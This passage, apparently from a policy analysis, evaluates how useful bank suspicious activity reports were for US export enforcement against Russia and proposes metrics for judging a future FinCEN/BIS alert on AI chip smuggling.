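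The early drop in the share of reports acted on looks even steeper. At the pace FinCEN recorded, banks had filed about 280 reports by the middle of May 2023, and a third of those would be 93. Seven months later, BIS had read more than 500 reports but had still acted on just under 100. Taken literally, the figures mean that over 200 extra reports led to almost no extra action. However, the one-third figure came from a remark at a law conference in May and may have covered only the reports BIS had read by then.

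There are several plausible reasons for the decline:

- The first reports often concerned old trading relationships with Russia, where the link was obvious.
- The global term brought in reports on China and other countries with which most trade is lawful.
- BIS needs time to act, so the newest reports always look less useful than they will turn out to be.
- Later reports may have repeated what BIS already knew about a network.
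- More banks may have been filing defensively.

Axelrod did not break his figures down, so they do not show which of these mattered most. He gave no separate count for the global term, under which a bank would report diverted AI chips. The December 2024 figure appears to be the latest public one. BIS gives no number of SARs in its account of 2025 enforcement.

A fall in the share of reports that BIS acted on is not necessarily bad. The number it acted on still rose from just under 100 to over 160 in the year to December 2024, and an analyst can dismiss a useless report in minutes. Banks do most of the work, and may spend hours on each report.

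"Acted on" is also a broad category. It includes sending a lead to an agent, advancing an existing case and preparing a proposal to add a company to the Entity List. A report can therefore count as acted on even if the agent later drops the lead.

### Investigations, detentions and listings

In FinCEN's press release on the 2023 analysis, Axelrod said that BIS had used the reports to start investigations and to put companies on the Entity List. FinCEN added that this work had led BIS to detain and seize shipments, but neither agency said how many.

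The totals for all sources are public. BIS detained about 559 shipments bound for Russia, worth over $284 million, between the invasion and the end of 2023, according to JD Supra. Kurland (2024), its deputy enforcement chief, told the Senate that by January 2024 BIS had more than 900 Russian parties on the Entity List, along with more than 200 in third countries that it tied to Russian evasion. In 2024 it listed 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey where hundreds of shell companies had diverted over $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia, according to its *Export Enforcement* review of that year.

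Bank reports may have been decisive for some of these actions and irrelevant to others. The totals can't substitute for the missing figure because they also change for reasons unrelated to bank reports. Nominations from BIS's enforcement staff put more than 465 parties on the Entity List in 2023, according to its review of that year, and more than 340 in 2024. BIS added 142 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Banks filed more export-control reports in 2024 than in 2023, so the number of listings evidently depends on policy as well as on leads.

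The same annual report lists 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 65 criminal convictions for fiscal year 2025. These totals cover everything BIS investigates, and several of the convictions involved guns or drugs.

Even a conviction would be hard to credit to a particular report. In the 2022 fiscal year, police and prosecutors nominated 26 successful cases for an award that FinCEN gives for good use of financial reports. Investigators had reviewed 2,715 filings in those cases, or about 100 each. Most of those filings probably added an account number or an address to what investigators already knew, which is useful but hard to measure as a percentage.

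### Who follows up

BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts in December 2024. Exporters made over 32 million shipments of dual-use goods in 2021, more than 200,000 for each of those agents. In January 2024, Axelrod pointed out that Homeland Security Investigations, which also pursues smugglers, had more agents in Tampa than BIS had nationwide.

According to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. An agent assigned a new lead from a bank would therefore already have, on average, 45 other matters to handle.

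BIS lacked people to investigate what it already had, so a better chip alert might only add to the backlog. Reading the reports was probably not the bottleneck. Divided among 40 analysts, 1,400 reports in two and a half years come to 35 each, although the analysts also review licence applications and choose which foreign buyers to inspect. The reports did not overwhelm the agents either. If each of the 160 useful ones had become a separate lead, every agent would have received about one in the whole period.

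This may be changing. BIS describes a "major ramp-up" of enforcement staff in 2026. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October, it asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more agents, which would nearly triple the 2024 number. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that it also includes 57 posts to generate leads and prosecute cases. Those posts may matter more for bank reports than the added agents, because someone has to turn a payment record into a lead before an agent can use it.

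Axelrod, now at the law firm Gibson Dunn, expects the extra agents to lead to more investigations and enforcement actions (*Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026)). That seems right, but it also makes it harder to tell whether banks' reporting has improved, since any rise in BIS chip cases in 2027 could be due to the new staff alone.

### Whether Russia received fewer goods

The evidence on Russian supply is mixed at best. In a January 2024 study, researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and an international working group on sanctions estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of the goods it needed for the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the restrictions. Smugglers charge a premium, so the quantity may have fallen further than the value, but Russia was not cut off from these goods.

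BIS found a similar problem in commercial customs data. In March 2024 it sent more than 20 American companies a list of over 600 foreign parties that were still selling dual-use goods to Russia, and asked the companies to stop supplying those parties. The list had about three times as many names as there were third-country evaders on the Entity List two months earlier.

BIS found these parties without a SAR, in import records that anyone could buy. For Russia, customs data may have been better for finding sellers, while bank reports were better for finding who paid them and who owned them. Customs data will help chip investigators less, because the same customs code covers an AI server and an office server.

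Russia might have imported even more without the alerts, but their effect cannot be isolated. FinCEN and BIS issued them to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. At the same time, BIS was adding hundreds of companies to the Entity List, stopping shipments, inspecting about 1,500 foreign buyers a year and writing to manufacturers about suspicious customers. Dozens of other countries also had their own controls.

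In December 2023, President Biden also threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. The fear of losing access to dollars gave a bank in Istanbul or Hong Kong a much stronger reason to refuse a payment than any list of red flags could. If imports fell in 2024, this threat would be a more obvious explanation than the two joint alerts.

The measures also affected one another. A bank report might help BIS list a company, the listing might lead other banks to report the company's partners, and the listed company's owners might then open a new firm under another name. The number of reports and listings would then be high, but the supply of chips could stay much the same.

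### How to measure a chip alert from the start

FinCEN and BIS should decide how to measure the results of an alert on AI chips before they issue it, because some of the records they will need are very hard to reconstruct later. They could start by searching the previous year's SARs for accelerator names and server models to see how many chip reports banks were already filing. Without this baseline, every chip report filed after the alert would look like a result of it.

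Four measures would cover most of what the Russian figures leave out:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Closest Russian figure |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the goods | Share of reports that identify an accelerator or AI server | Most transaction details did not specify the item |
| Leading to a case | Share of each quarter's reports that start or advance an investigation within two years | About 11% acted on, including Entity List work |
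| Speed | Median days from payment to report and from report to BIS's first action | None in the FinCEN analysis or Axelrod's figures |
| Feedback | Share of filers that hear within six months what was useful | One public analysis after 14 months, plus meetings with some banks |

Naming the goods is the easiest part of the reports to improve, since a bank can often ask its customer for an invoice. An analyst could check a random sample of 100 reports each year and record whether each gives a product, a price per unit and a destination. If banks still write only "electronics" after a year, probably either the alert describes the goods poorly or banks can't find out more, and FinCEN could ask them which.

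"Leading to a case" needs a stricter definition than "acted on". BIS should track each quarter's reports as a group, so that new reports that haven't had time to produce a case don't lower the average. It should count new investigations, help with existing ones, detentions, Entity List proposals and charges separately. When a report produces none of these, an analyst could record one of five reasons: the trade was lawful, the report lacked detail, BIS already knew, the case was outside its reach, or no agent was free. Recording the reason would take seconds and would have explained the decline in the Russian figures.

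It is at least as important to know how many chip investigations began with a bank report. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, already publish this kind of figure. In the 2022 fiscal year, 15.8% of their investigations resulted directly from BSA data, which includes reports on cash as well as SARs, and 84.2% had at least one filing on the main subject, according to FinCEN. The next year, 77% of the investigations that started from BSA data used SARs (IRS).

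The figure is 15.8% or 84.2%, depending on the wording. BIS should publish both, because an agency that wants to look good can quote the higher one, which includes cases in which the investigators had heard of the suspect some other way.

Speed matters more for AI servers than for most subjects of SARs. In the model filing, the servers are due to fly 22 days after the deposit arrives, so a bank that reported on its 30-day deadline would file after they had left. BIS should therefore also publish the share of reports on which an agent acted before the goods left the country. The SAR form already records the dates of the payment and the filing, so BIS would only have to add the dates when an analyst first read the report and when the first action was taken.

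Banks received little public feedback on their Russia-related reports. FinCEN published its analysis more than 14 months after the first alert. In November 2023, FinCEN, BIS and the Treasury's sanctions office held an online meeting on Russian evasion with small and mid-sized banks (FinCEN). Such meetings are useful to the banks that attend, but compliance officers at other banks may never learn whether anyone read their reports.

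Every six months, the agencies could send all filers a page listing the number of chip reports, the share that BIS used and the details most often missing. The agencies could then check whether the next reports from the same banks included those details.

This would take some effort at a time when the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry (Powers 2026, *Mind the Gap*). But it would cost much less than hiring agents to chase vague reports.

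FinCEN could also count how often banks share information with each other. A provision called section 314(b) lets registered institutions do this when they suspect money laundering or terrorism, and some chip smuggling involves laundering. In the 2023 fiscal year, filers mentioned such sharing in over 26,400 SARs, about 0.6% of the total (FinCEN). The percentage should be higher for SARs about chips, since one bank rarely sees the whole deal.

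If banks file 100 chip reports a year and 11 lead to a case, a rise to 15 the next year could easily be chance. The agencies would need several years of data, or much larger changes, before they could say that one version of the alert worked better than another.

A staged release would show more clearly whether the alert changed what banks report. FinCEN sometimes sends banks non-public advisories, so it could send the detailed red flags to a random half of the banks with many hardware and freight customers, then to the other half six months later. If the first group filed more reports that BIS could use, that would be good evidence that the alert helped. However, the second group might miss a shipment in the meantime. A shorter delay would reduce that risk but leave fewer reports to compare.

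Even this trial would not show whether fewer chips reached China. To help assess that, the agencies could track the gap between the price of smuggled servers there and the normal price. A widening gap would suggest that smuggling had become harder, but licensed H200 sales and shortages also affect the price, so any evaluation should treat the gap as secondary evidence.

The agencies should not set a target for the number of reports. Banks could meet it within a month by reporting every customer that sells servers, and the other measures would get worse.
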